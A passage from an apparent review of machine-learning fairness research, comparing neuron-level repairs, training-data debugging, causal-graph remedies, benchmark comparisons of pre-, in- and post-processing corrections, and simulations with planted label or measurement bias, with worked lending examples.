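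Zhang and Sun also assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, but many inputs in Adult are closely related. If an intervention sets everyone's marital status to "never married", some people still have "husband" or "wife" in the family relationship column. The training data contained no such people, so the network's predictions about them may not mean much.

### A cause inside the model and a cause in the world

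Even a perfect analysis of the network would describe only its computation, not the society that produced the data. Two lenders could have identical records even if one's labels are biased against women, while at the other women really do repay less often because they earn less. The same training procedure would produce the same network for both, so any diagnosis of the network would lead to the same recommendation. But only the first lender should correct its labels, because the second lender's labels are accurate.

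Unfairness can have a cause inside the model, meaning a component, such as a neuron, that would change the predictions if altered. It can also have a cause in the world, meaning a process, such as a lender's practice for recording defaults, that would change the data if altered. The two can coincide when the unfairness enters in training. If a network fits women badly because most of the records come from men, diagnosing the network may find the right place to intervene. When the unfairness enters before training, the responsible neurons are a late step in the process that produces it. To find where it began, the lender needs information from outside the data, such as a review of a sample of defaults by someone who does not know the borrowers' sex.

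### Repairing the responsible neurons

Zhang and Sun adapted their measure of responsibility from CARE, a tool that Jun Sun had developed with other colleagues to edit a network without retraining it. As Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, CARE freezes each hidden neuron in turn and feeds the network pairs of artificial people who differ only in the protected attribute. It ranks the neurons by the average difference between the two predictions and takes the top 10% for repair. It then searches for new weights for these neurons that minimise

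(1 − α) × (share of pairs with different predictions) + α × (1 − accuracy)

where α sets the importance of accuracy. The search uses particle swarm optimisation, in which 20 candidate solutions move through the space of possible weights. Each is drawn towards the best point it has found itself and the best point that any of them has found.

CARE reduced the gap between groups by 61.9% on average in six tests on Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing. Only three of the six repairs met the target of a gap no larger than 1 point, though Sun and colleagues describe all of them as successful.

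They also tested whether it matters which neurons the search adjusts. The averages below come from their results for the six fairness tests.

| Weights adjusted | Reduction in gap | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by CARE | 62% | 1.5 points |
| Neurons chosen at random | 74% | 11.8 points |
| Neurons chosen by gradients, a non-causal measure of influence | 74% | 17.8 points |
| All weights, with the same time limit | 68% | 20.1 points |

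Randomly chosen neurons reduced unfairness more than the ones CARE selected as the source of the bias. CARE's selection did protect accuracy, but these figures are poor evidence that it finds that source. One reason may be that CARE's ranking has the same flaw as the rule derived from it. If a single neuron carries all the information about sex, freezing it makes the two predictions in each pair identical, so CARE ranks that neuron last.

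Testing on artificial people also misses most of the bias. Sun and colleagues generated these people by assuming that all characteristics are independent, so sex has no connection with marital status or working hours. Their network for Adult had a gap of 1.3 points between men and women on this artificial data. Zhang and Sun found a gap of 24.9 points on real records, with a different network trained on the same dataset. Much of the difference probably comes from indirect influence, which CARE does not measure.

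CARE did less well in a later test. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to nine combinations of dataset and attribute and measured the share of people whose prediction depended on the protected attribute alone. CARE reduced this share by 57% on the full datasets, but by only 27% on 100,000 randomly generated inputs. On the full datasets, it increased the share in three of the nine combinations. A much simpler method briefly trained the network further on copies of records with the protected attribute flipped and the outcome unchanged. It reduced the share by 61% on the full datasets and 60% on the random inputs, and lost slightly less accuracy than CARE.

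Ma and colleagues' own method, ProF, repairs the network without locating the neurons responsible for bias. For each of 100 people, it calculates bounds on the network's internal values across all versions of that person with different protected attributes. It adjusts the earlier layers to bring these bounds closer together, then changes the last layer until all versions of each person are guaranteed to get the same decision. The guarantee covers only those 100 people, but the share of affected people also fell by 96% on the full datasets and 93% on the random inputs.

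Even a complete guarantee of this kind would cover only the direct effect. A network that never receives the protected attribute satisfies it automatically, even if the network relies heavily on proxies.

In *FairFLRep*, Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025) justify repairing neurons by arguing that a network can pick up subtle links to a protected attribute even from balanced data, and that retraining may not correct the neurons responsible. The argument is strongest for images, which have no column for a developer to delete. For example, a network can infer a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which human observers cannot do. In tests on four image datasets and four tables of personal data, their method improved fairness more consistently than existing methods and preserved accuracy.

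Openja and colleagues locate the root cause of bias in what the network has learned. This is the first step in the causal chain only if the bias began in training. If the bias came from the data, the developer will probably have to repeat the repair whenever someone trains a new network on the same data.

### Finding the responsible training records

Gopher, a system by Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, traces bias back one step further, to the training data. Its definition of a root cause is a set of training records whose removal, followed by retraining, makes the model less biased without reversing the bias. The responsibility of a set is

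(bias before removal − bias after removal) / bias before removal

Retraining the model without each possible set of records would take far too long, so Gopher estimates the effect of a removal with influence functions, which approximate how a model's parameters would change if certain records had been absent. It considers only sets that fit a short description, such as "women aged 45 or over". The search starts with single conditions, combines the promising ones, and discards descriptions that overlap heavily with better ones.

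In the German Credit data, where the model favoured older people, women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the records. Removing them reduced the bias by 55.2%. Men aged 45 or over who had repaid all their credits on time made up 6.25%, and removing them reduced the bias by 35.8%. Pradhan and colleagues confirmed both figures by retraining. They suggest that these records may contain errors and need attention.

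The records may equally be correct. Most of the older people in these groups had good credit ratings, and any model will favour older people less if the developer deletes the records of older people with good ratings. The lender could similarly delete the records of 33 of the 60 women who would default. The remaining women would repay about 60% of the time, the same as the men, and the deleted records would meet Gopher's definition of a root cause as long as the gap did not reverse. This would be true whether the women's labels were wrong, the sample was skewed, or the women had earned too little to repay. Gopher finds records that sustain a gap, but someone still has to find out why those records look as they do.

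Gopher's ranking can also hide a known cause of bias. Adult reports household income for married people, who make up about 47% of the records, and removing their records eliminates almost all of the bias. But married people do not appear among Gopher's top explanations because its score favours small groups.

Instead of deleting records, Gopher can look for a change to their features that reduces bias, but some of the results are troubling. Pradhan and colleagues applied the system to 72,548 police stops in New York, with a model that predicted whether officers would frisk the person. One group consisted of white people who seemed to be sizing up a potential victim but whom officers did not frisk, which the researchers call a clear case of discrimination. Deleting this group reduced the bias by 8.2%. Changing the group's records to show that these people had not been sizing up a victim reduced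 it by 13.7%. If the officers were too lenient, the bias lies in their decision not to frisk, yet this repair leaves that decision in the data and changes the evidence for frisking instead.

The estimates are also less reliable for neural networks, where Pradhan and colleagues found that influence functions greatly understated the effect of removing a group. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (2024) uses a different approximation to find harmful records and cancel their influence without full retraining. This approximation improved fairness on three datasets with little loss of performance. The standard calculation did about as well with careful tuning, but failed to improve fairness under some other settings.

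### Choosing a remedy from a causal graph of the world

In *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024) start from a graph of the process that produced the data. They sort the ways a protected attribute can relate to an outcome into four classes and recommend a remedy for each.

| Class | Place of the protected attribute in the graph | Remedy |
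|---|---|---|
| Problematic | It influences the outcome directly, through other variables, or both, and all its effects point the same way | Remove the attribute and reduce its influence on any intermediate variables |
| Unproblematic | It has no connection with the outcome | None, or remove it along with the variables it influences |
| Blocked | It influences a variable that does not affect the outcome but shares a cause with it | Remove both the attribute and that variable, or neither |
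| Opposing effects | Its direct and indirect effects point in opposite directions | Remove both the attribute and the intermediate variable, or neither |

The blocked class shows why deleting the protected attribute can backfire. Cohausz and colleagues imagine a school that predicts results in one course from results in an earlier one. Motivation affects both results, but the teacher of the earlier course marks one sex down. Suppose that teacher takes 10 points off women's marks. A woman with 60 is then as motivated as a man with 70, and a model given both sex and mark can adjust for this. If the developer deletes sex and keeps the mark, the model will underestimate women's results in the later course, even though that course is marked fairly.

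If the data do not record motivation, the same situation looks like two opposing effects of gender. Women seem to do worse in the earlier course, but then to do better in the later one than their earlier marks would predict. Cohausz and colleagues' software, *causalfair*, checks for effects with opposite signs like these and alerts the user when it finds them.

Discrimination can also make the direct and indirect effects point in opposite directions. Suppose women have better grades than men, but an employer hires fewer women than men with the same grades. Leaving both gender and grades in the data would then teach the model the employer's discrimination. The user cannot tell the two situations apart from the signs of the effects, so they have to know whether the recorded outcome is fair. Cohausz and colleagues leave the final judgment to an expert.

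Developers often have to learn the graph from data as well, which introduces errors. Cohausz and colleagues generated data from eight known graphs and tried to recover them with three algorithms. They gave the algorithms the background knowledge that nothing influences a protected attribute and that the outcome influences nothing else. This raised the share of true arrows the best algorithm found from 58% to 73%, and cut its false arrows from 38% to 19% of the number of true ones. With this knowledge, it correctly classified more than 75% of the problematic attributes and about 67% of the blocked ones, but only about 35% of those with opposing effects. The algorithms often labelled the last kind as problematic, which would lead a developer to delete the attribute and bias the predictions.

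Sometimes the data fit several causal graphs equally well. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) examined which settings of a logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, matter most for fairness. For COMPAS, one setting ranked second in importance under one graph but outside the top four under an equivalent graph. The study also found that two common post-processing methods were not always robust to changes in the data.

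A correct causal graph may still not be enough to choose a remedy, because an arrow from sex to recorded repayment could represent biased labels or real hardship. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) compares measurement bias, in which the data misstate the facts, with historical bias, in which the data accurately describe an unjust situation. The two leave very similar patterns in the data. In the paper's experiments, enforcing demographic parity satisfied every group fairness measure when the label or a feature contained measurement bias. Under historical bias, the available corrections involved clear trade-offs.

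A developer can use a list that matches corrections to types of bias only after finding out which type the data contain, which is the harder part of the problem. *FairSelect* (2026), a software framework for comparing corrections, for example, matches label bias with a method that changes labels near the decision boundary, and errors in particular subgroups with a method that adjusts predictions.

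## Benchmark comparisons of corrections before, during and after training

A developer who cannot find the source of the bias can still try several corrections and keep the one with the best results. Researchers do this on a large scale in benchmark studies, where they apply many corrections to the same data and plot each resulting model by its accuracy and unfairness. The models that no other model beats on both counts form the Pareto frontier. A benchmark of 11,000 models contradicts the common view that in-processing, or correction during training, typically achieves the best trade-off. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) takes that view, on the grounds that in-processing optimises accuracy and fairness together.

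### Post-processing the most accurate model

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt tested whether newer methods improve on group-specific thresholds, which Hardt had helped to introduce in 2016. They used five prediction tasks from a US census survey, such as predicting income or employment, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each and four racial groups. They trained gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, both alone and combined with two pre-processing and three in-processing methods. They trained each of the 20 resulting combinations with 50 random settings, for a total of 1,000 models per task. They also repeated the five tasks with only two racial groups and added a survey of medical spending, which brought the total to 11 evaluations.

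They measure unfairness as the largest difference between any two groups in true positive or false positive rates. For the lender in the earlier table, this difference is 20 percentage points.

Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted earlier comparisons. One was comparing methods that left different amounts of unfairness. Many methods only narrow the gap in error rates between groups, but researchers usually made post-processing close it completely, partly because popular software offered no other option. Closing the gap completely reduces accuracy more than narrowing it does, so post-processing looked worse than it was. Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

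The other error is comparing methods that use different underlying models. If a new method uses gradient boosting and its competitor adjusts the thresholds of a logistic regression, the new method may score higher only because gradient boosting predicts better. Unprocessing addresses this by recovering the unconstrained model implicit in a fairness-constrained one.

1. Train the 1,000 models on 60% of the records.
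2. Unprocess each model on a separate 20%. Keep its scores, but give each group whichever threshold makes the decisions most accurate, ignoring fairness.
3. Select the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Post-process this one model. For each permitted gap, starting from zero and rising in steps of one percentage point, find the most accurate thresholds.
5. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on the remaining 20% of the records.

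Suppose model A has no fairness constraint, an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 30 points. Model B, trained with a fairness penalty, has an accuracy of 79% and a gap of 5 points, so neither model is better on both measures. After unprocessing, B has an accuracy of 81% and a gap of 28 points, so A has slightly better scores. If A also ranks higher at other gaps, new thresholds for A should give more than 79% accuracy at a gap of 5 points.

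In all 11 evaluations, the most accurate model with thresholds applied matched or beat every other model at every level of unfairness, within the margin of error. The pre-processing methods had poor trade-offs. Exponentiated gradient was one of the two best in-processing methods. It trains a series of models with changing penalties for errors, and took at least ten times as long as plain gradient boosting. Finding the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

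Fairness methods can still be useful during training. In three of the five main tasks, gradient boosting combined with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores. Cruz and Hardt advise getting the best scores by any means and setting the thresholds afterwards.

Theory also supports the result. Hardt, Price and Srebro had proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, thresholds on them are close to the best way of achieving equalized odds. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on large tabular datasets. Other researchers have constructed cases where thresholds do badly, but none appeared in these tests. The evidence is weaker for small datasets, because results on the medical survey, which has 49,075 records, were much less certain. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. Two of the 11 evaluations also provide little evidence, because with two racial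 groups the gap was below one point before any correction.

### Causal repairs in a comparison of 18 methods

Neither of the pre-processing methods in that benchmark uses a causal graph. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 variants of 13 methods, including four causal repairs, on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Two of the repairs come from Zhang, Wu and Wu, and the other two are versions of Capuchin. Babak Salimi, who led the work on Capuchin, co-wrote the paper. All the pre-processing and post-processing methods used logistic regression as the classifier.

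The table shows selected results, averaged over five splits of the data. The total effect is the size of the estimated change in the share of favourable predictions, in percentage points, from intervening on the protected attribute, regardless of which group it favours. The row for exponentiated gradient comes from a supplementary test.

| Correction | Adult: accuracy | Total effect | COMPAS: accuracy | Total effect | German: accuracy | Total effect |
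|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16 | 68% | 27 | 77% | 13 |
| Causal repair of all paths | 82% | 9 | 59% | 4 | 71% | 5 |
| Causal repair of the direct effect | 81% | 13 | 64% | 15 | 74% | 10 |
| Capuchin, MaxSAT | 81% | 10 | 62% | 9 | 68% | 9 |
| Capuchin, matrix factorisation | 78% | 10 | 62% | 12 | 70% | 10 |
| Resampling with the reweighing weights | 77% | 14 | 61% | 22 | 72% | 13 |
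| In-processing for parity, limited loss of accuracy | 82% | 2 | 65% | 17 | 74% | 18 |
| Exponentiated gradient for equalized odds | 81% | 7 | 66% | 3 | 75% | 31 |
| Post-processing for equalized odds | 78% | 12 | 62% | 20 | 71% | 30 |
| Reject option classification | 76% | 4 | 60% | 8 | 67% | 25 |

All four causal repairs reduced the total effect on all three datasets, and few other methods did. Islam and colleagues conclude that non-causal methods balance the statistics but make causal biases worse. Some of their results support this. On COMPAS, resampling reduced the direct effect of race from 13 points to 1 but raised the indirect effect from 14 to 21.

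But some methods in the table reduced the causal effect more than the causal repairs did, without using a causal graph. On Adult, in-processing for parity left a total effect of 2 points with 82% accuracy, while the best causal repair left 9 points at the same accuracy. On COMPAS, exponentiated gradient left a slightly smaller effect than any causal repair and was 7 points more accurate than the repair with the closest effect.

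The comparison is somewhat unfair to Capuchin and the direct-effect repair, because they are designed to preserve some of the influence that the total effect includes. The causal repairs' main advantage is consistency, and that depends heavily on German Credit, where several other methods more than doubled the total effect. This dataset has only 1,000 records, and Cruz and Hardt excluded it partly because its coding makes it impossible to recover a person's sex accurately, which is the protected attribute here. Approving everyone would be about 70% accurate, since 70% of the applicants are good credit risks, and neither version of Capuchin exceeded that accuracy.

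Some of the causal estimates also look wrong. If nothing in the graph influences sex, the total effect of sex should equal the difference between the rates at which men and women are predicted to have a high income. After resampling on Adult, the classifier predicted a high income for only about 8% of people, based on its reported precision and recall, and women received this prediction about 79% as often as men. The difference is therefore roughly 2 percentage points, but the reported total effect is 14 points.

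Causal repairs were among the slowest methods. When Islam and colleagues increased the number of attributes from 2 to 10, the running time of several pre-processing methods appeared to grow exponentially, but the MaxSAT version of Capuchin became faster because it had fewer constraints to satisfy. This part of the comparison is out of date, since CausalPre, from Zheng and colleagues, quickly repairs data with many more attributes.

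Accuracy and fairness varied little for most methods over ten random splits of the Adult dataset, and no family of methods stood out as more or less stable. Changing the type of classifier had a larger effect, noticeably altering the results of pre-processing but hardly affecting those of post-processing.

Errors in the training data had a larger effect. Islam and colleagues corrupted the COMPAS records of half of the Black defendants and a tenth of the others, for example by swapping age with the number of prior convictions. Most pre-processing and in-processing methods lost 5–10% of their accuracy. Post-processing kept its fairness scores when the errors were in age and convictions, which it does not use, but did worse when race and reoffending were missing and software had to fill them in. Causal repair may therefore need cleaner records than changing thresholds does, although poor records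 on one group may be the reason for the repair.

### Why the studies disagree about post-processing

Islam and colleagues found post-processing 2–5% less accurate than other methods with the same fairness target, the opposite of what Cruz and Hardt found. The main reason is probably that the two studies applied post-processing to different models and outputs. Cruz and Hardt set thresholds on the scores of their best model, which was always a form of gradient boosting. Islam and colleagues used logistic regression, and their version of equalized odds post-processing received only the model's yes-or-no predictions. It could reverse some decisions at random, but it could not change the borderline cases first, as a threshold does.

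On Adult, this version did not even achieve equalized odds. The gap in true positive rates rose from 9 to 10 points, and the gap in true negative rates fell from 8 to 7. Accuracy fell by 6 points, and the share of people who would have received a different prediction if only their recorded sex had changed rose from 7% to 35%. These results show the risk of reversing decisions at random but provide little evidence about well-chosen thresholds.

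More recent work mostly supports Cruz and Hardt on this point. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tried 10,000 pairs of thresholds on a logistic regression for the Adult dataset and clearly beat an in-processing method, although it chose the best pairs on the same records it used for testing. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits in-processing into two steps, learning to predict accurately and adjusting the predictions for fairness. Applying the second step to a finished model matched ordinary in-processing almost exactly.

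Good thresholds still depend on the records used to choose them. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a standard threshold tool in eight evaluations. The tool narrowed the gap in favourable predictions in only 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was below 5 points.

Most of the failures on large gaps were measurement errors. Narla's measure compares the most favoured group with the least favoured one, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When only groups with at least 30 test records were compared, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 cases. The remaining failure was a random forest predicting the results of 395 mathematics students. The forest had almost memorised its training records, and thresholds chosen on those records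 increased the gap from 24 points to 36. Thresholds chosen on separate records reduced it to less than 1 point. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, enforces fairness on separate validation data to avoid this problem, as Cruz and Hardt did.

Narla's study also shows that a correction can equalize groups by changing everyone's treatment. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The tool lowered this ratio to 0.97 by raising predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. The original model used a preset threshold, while the tool maximized balanced accuracy, which weights defaults and repayments equally. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the fairness constraint with the effect of a new goal.

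The best method also depends on the fairness metric. Cruz and Hardt's result covers only equalized odds, whereas Islam and colleagues also tested methods that aim at demographic parity or causal fairness. In *FairRF* (2026), reweighing with logistic regression was best for demographic parity, post-processing with a random forest was best for the average difference in error rates, and no method was clearly best on a third measure. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) found no consistently best method even among post-processing methods. In Zhang and Sun's 90-case trial, the best method also varied by dataset.

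How much tuning matters seems to depend on the data. For image models, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) used more than 10,000 GPU hours to tune each method separately. Ordinary training choices, such as the optimizer, consistently changed the trade-off, so a comparison with fixed settings can mislead. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) used synthetic tabular data generated under a privacy guarantee. Fairness gains were modest and inconsistent, and trying 25 settings for each in-processing method made little difference.

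Some developers cannot reach the frontier that Cruz and Hardt found, because group-specific thresholds require the protected attribute at the moment of decision. A lender that does not record applicants' sex, for example, cannot set thresholds by sex. Fair data adaptation has the same limitation. Reweighing and many in-processing methods need the attribute only during training. *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes* (2024) notes that most post-processing methods are not directly comparable when the attribute is unavailable, though one called Linear Post-Processing works without it.

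None of these studies compares a causal data repair with carefully tuned thresholds on a strong model. Islam and colleagues came closest, but they used weak post-processing methods. Theory suggests that, under equalized odds, a repair could do little better than thresholds on a model whose scores are close to the best possible for the recorded labels, even if the repair completely removed the source of the bias.

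### A causal graph of the trade-offs

Because results depend heavily on the metric, a developer needs to know which metrics conflict and why. In *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) study these conflicts with a causal graph of the development process rather than of society. The graph's 46 variables include 12 corrections, the size of a neural network, and measures of accuracy, fairness and robustness. The team applied each correction to varying shares of the training data, trained networks on the resulting data, and used an algorithm to infer the graph's arrows from the measurements.

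To analyse a trade-off, they then do the following.

1. Estimate the average effect of a correction on two metrics, such as accuracy and the gap in favourable predictions. There is a trade-off if one improves and the other gets worse.
2. List the possible causes. These are the variables that influence both metrics, along with either metric if it influences the other.
3. For each possible cause, estimate what would happen if an intervention moved it from its value without the correction to its value with the correction. It counts as a cause if this improves one metric and worsens the other.

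The number of corrections that showed a trade-off between accuracy and fairness depended heavily on the fairness metric. In the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, Ji and colleagues found that 8 of the 12 corrections involved a trade-off between accuracy and the difference in favourable prediction rates between men and women. When they used the ratio of those rates instead, only one did.

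Fairness metrics appeared as causes 158 times in the comparisons of fairness with performance and of group with individual fairness. Most of these, 107, were measured on the training set, while 29 described the data and 22 were measured on the test set. Ji and colleagues advise developers to watch fairness during training and to use several metrics. For group fairness, they recommend the average odds difference, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. For individual fairness, they recommend the Theil index, a measure of inequality that economists also apply to incomes.

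They also recommend testing robustness. They attacked the networks in two ways, by making small changes to the inputs to reverse a prediction and by trying to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. On German Credit, most pairs of fairness and robustness metrics showed a trade-off under at least one correction. A lender that makes its decisions fairer could, without noticing, also make it easier to find out whose records were in its training data.

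The graph can also help combine corrections. For sex in the Adult dataset, the combination chosen by Ji and colleagues reduced the gap from 17.3 points to 0.1, whereas Zhang and Sun's selection rule reduced it to 11.2. Accuracy was 83.6% with the combination and 84.0% with the rule.

The reliability of the causal claims is less clear. Ji and colleagues inferred six graphs, one for each combination of dataset and protected attribute. The graphs had an average of 138 arrows, but only 14 arrows appeared in all six. Six doctoral students checked samples of the graphs and rejected 2% to 10% of the arrows. They saw the inferred arrows before giving their opinions, which may have encouraged them to agree.

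Treating a metric as a cause is also a problem because developers cannot set the average odds difference on the training set directly. They can only change the data or the model, and two changes that produce the same average odds difference may affect accuracy differently. The graph may still predict the results of familiar corrections, but it has no variable for how the data came about, so it cannot explain why the classifier was unfair.

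### Accuracy measured against biased labels

Benchmarks normally count a prediction as correct if it matches the recorded label. When labels are biased, this can make the better classifier look worse on both accuracy and fairness.

Suppose the lender's records show that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women repaid. Staff wrongly recorded ten women who paid late as having defaulted, so 50 women actually repaid. One classifier predicts true repayment perfectly and approves 60 men and 50 women. A second reproduces the records and approves 60 men and 40 women. Scored against the records, the first classifier is wrong about ten people, so its accuracy is 95%. It also appears to approve 17% of the women who defaulted and none of the men who defaulted, which violates equalized odds. The second has an accuracy of 100% and no gap in error rates. Wachter and colleagues' term "bias preserving" fits equalized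 odds well here.

A data repair that corrected those ten labels would move the classifier away from the frontier, while group-specific thresholds chosen to match the records would keep it on the frontier. The advantage of post-processing in Cruz and Hardt's benchmark therefore shows that it satisfies equalized odds against recorded outcomes efficiently, but it cannot show that post-processing addresses the cause of the unfairness better than a causal repair would. Cruz and Hardt take no position on whether anyone should equalize error rates.

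In simulations, Leininger and colleagues trained a series of models on biased credit data, increasing the penalty for unequal predictions from one model to the next. As the penalty grew, the models' AUC fell on test data with the same bias but rose on test data from the simulated fair world. The apparent drop in performance came from scoring the models against biased outcomes.

They found the same reversal with the Wisconsin mortgage applications, but there they had to create the fair test data by adapting the real records. Because the adaptation removes the difference between racial groups, models with more equal predictions tend to score better on the adapted data whether or not the original approvals were biased.

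## Simulations with a planted cause or a wrong causal graph

Leininger and colleagues could score their simulated lending models against a fair world because they created that world themselves. Other researchers use the same approach to test corrections against one cause of bias. They take data that they treat as unbiased, corrupt a copy in a known way, and train and correct a classifier using only the corrupted copy. They then compare its predictions with the uncorrupted labels. Ordinary benchmarks do not allow this comparison because nobody knows what their labels would have been without bias.

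Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) present software for such tests in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*. In one demonstration, they deleted some of one group's training records and applied a pre-processing method that removes correlations between the protected attribute and the other features. When they tested the model on data with the same bias, the method seemed to improve it as the bias grew, but the method made little difference on the unbiased data.

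### A proof that a fairness constraint can undo bias

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate if the training data are biased in certain ways. An example of their model is a lender with biased records about women, who make up a share r of the applicants. The best possible classifier may use different rules for men and women, but it approves the same share p of each sex and is wrong about any applicant with the same probability η. Men and women therefore repay equally often.

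The bias affects only the women's records. A woman who repaid stays in the data with probability β₊, and one who defaulted with probability β₋, which produces selection bias. Staff then record each remaining repayment as a default with probability ν, which produces label bias. The lender looks for the classifier with the fewest errors on these records, but considers only classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity, also measured on these records. This search finds the best possible classifier if

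(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first condition means that refusing everyone would produce more recorded errors than the best classifier does, and the second means that approving everyone would too.

Suppose 300 men and 100 women apply. The best classifier approves half of each group and is wrong 20% of the time. No records are missing, but staff misrecord half of the women's repayments. "Promising" applicants are those the best classifier approves.

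| | Applicants | Would repay | Recorded as repaid | Recorded as defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising men | 150 | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Other men | 150 | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Promising women | 50 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Other women | 50 | 10 | 5 | 45 |

According to the records, most promising women default. An unconstrained classifier therefore approves the promising men and refuses every woman, which produces 85 recorded errors, while the best classifier produces 95. Refusing every woman violates equal opportunity, but the best classifier satisfies it by approving 80% of the men and women recorded as having repaid (120 of 150 men and 20 of 25 women). Refusing everyone would also satisfy it but would produce 175 errors, and approving everyone would produce 225. The left-hand sides of the two conditions are 0.40 and 0.65, so the constrained search finds the best classifier. With the same error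 rates, the search would fail if women made up more than 75% of the applicants, because refusing everyone would then produce fewer recorded errors.

The constraint works because staff misrecord repayments at random. The 25 women still recorded as having repaid are representative of the 50 who did, so the true positive rate is the same on the biased records as on accurate ones. The false positive rate differs, however. On the biased records, the best classifier approves 40% of the women recorded as having defaulted and 20% of the men, so equalized odds rules it out.

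Blum and Stangl also examine reweighting. If each woman recorded as having repaid counts three times, repayments make up half of the women's records, as they do for men, and training finds the best classifier. Reweighting can fail when both kinds of bias are present. Suppose 30 of 120 women would repay and the best classifier identifies them perfectly. If two thirds of the defaulters' records are missing and staff misrecord half of the repayments, 15 of the remaining 60 records show a repayment. This is the same 25% as among all 120 women, so reweighting changes nothing. But among the women who would repay, recorded defaults equal recorded repayments, and any further bias would lead the classifier to refuse them all.

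Demographic parity fails if records are missing. For example, suppose a perfect classifier would approve half of all women. If half the records of women who repaid are gone, it approves only a third of the women left. Blum and Stangl also rule out demographic parity for label bias, but it works in the lending example. No records are missing there, so the best classifier approves half of each sex, and no other classifier with equal approval rates makes fewer recorded errors.

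*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) builds on the fact that the most accurate classifier under equal opportunity or demographic parity applies a separate threshold to the best score for each group. A lender could therefore reach the same classifier by post-processing instead of constrained training, without tracing the bias to any record.

### How much data recovery takes

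The proof assumes unlimited data. To see what happens with less, Akpinar and colleagues simulated a minority that makes up 20% of the population, deleted various shares of its positive cases, and trained a logistic regression under equalized odds, which in theory also corrects for missing records. On unbiased test data, the model's predictions matched the best classifier's in an average of 84% of cases with 300 training records, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. With 300 records and 90% of the minority's positive cases deleted, they matched in only about 64% of minority cases. Even with 3,000 records, an uncorrected model did better when no more than 20% of the minority's positive cases were deleted.

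These figures probably overstate how much data a typical application needs, because the simulated labels were so noisy that even the best classifier was wrong 40% of the time. But the model had only seven parameters, far fewer than most models in use.

Akpinar and colleagues also used 30,000 records to test conditions that the theorem does not cover. In one test, the best classifier approved 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and 40% of the minority's positive cases were missing. The corrected model agreed with the best classifier on 42% of minority cases, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. At this noise level, the best classifier's true positive rate is 86% for the majority and 60% for the minority, so a model that satisfies equalized odds has to differ from it. Agreement also fell when label errors were more common in one group than in the other. Removing one feature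 for some of the minority did little harm, but removing it for all of them lowered agreement in that group to 64%.

Group-specific thresholds performed much like the training constraint when the theorem's conditions held. The two methods' results differed in some of the other tests, and the training constraint did better when features were missing.

### A real gap or a mismeasured one

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, generate data in which a gap between groups is either real or a product of measurement. A simplified version of their equations, with W equal to 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the other, is

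true value = personal variation − a × W

recorded value = true value − b × W + noise

The number a sets the strength of historical bias, such as lower skills caused by worse schooling, and b sets the strength of measurement bias, such as a test that understates skills. Either bias can affect a feature or the label. The team trained random forests on the data, then tried removing the protected attribute and setting thresholds for demographic parity or equal opportunity.

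When the feature had a historical gap, removing the protected attribute had no effect, because the feature carried the same information. Thresholds for demographic parity equalized approval rates but reduced accuracy more as the gap grew. When the feature was only mismeasured, the uncorrected model needed no correction because it used group membership to undo the measurement error. Removing the protected attribute therefore lowered accuracy and produced gaps on every fairness measure.

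Baumann and colleagues' results for mismeasured labels seem to contradict Blum and Stangl's. They found that thresholds for equal opportunity did not work, while removing the protected attribute or enforcing demographic parity corrected the bias completely. The results probably differ because the two teams planted different errors. Blum and Stangl changed labels at random, but the equations above shift everyone in the group by the same amount, which mainly changes the labels of people near the cut-off.

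Suppose 50 women would repay and staff misrecord the 20 weakest of them as defaulters. A lender that approves 80% of the women recorded as having repaid approves the strongest 24 of the remaining 30. It also approves 80% of the men, so it seems to treat both groups alike, but it has approved only 48% of the women who would repay. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use the labels. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that it works this well only because their planted bias is a uniform shift.

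*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reuses this generator and points out that its historical and measurement bias in the label are mathematically equivalent. The simulated corrections score differently in the two cases only because the researchers choose which label counts as true.

### Three causes of bias in medical images

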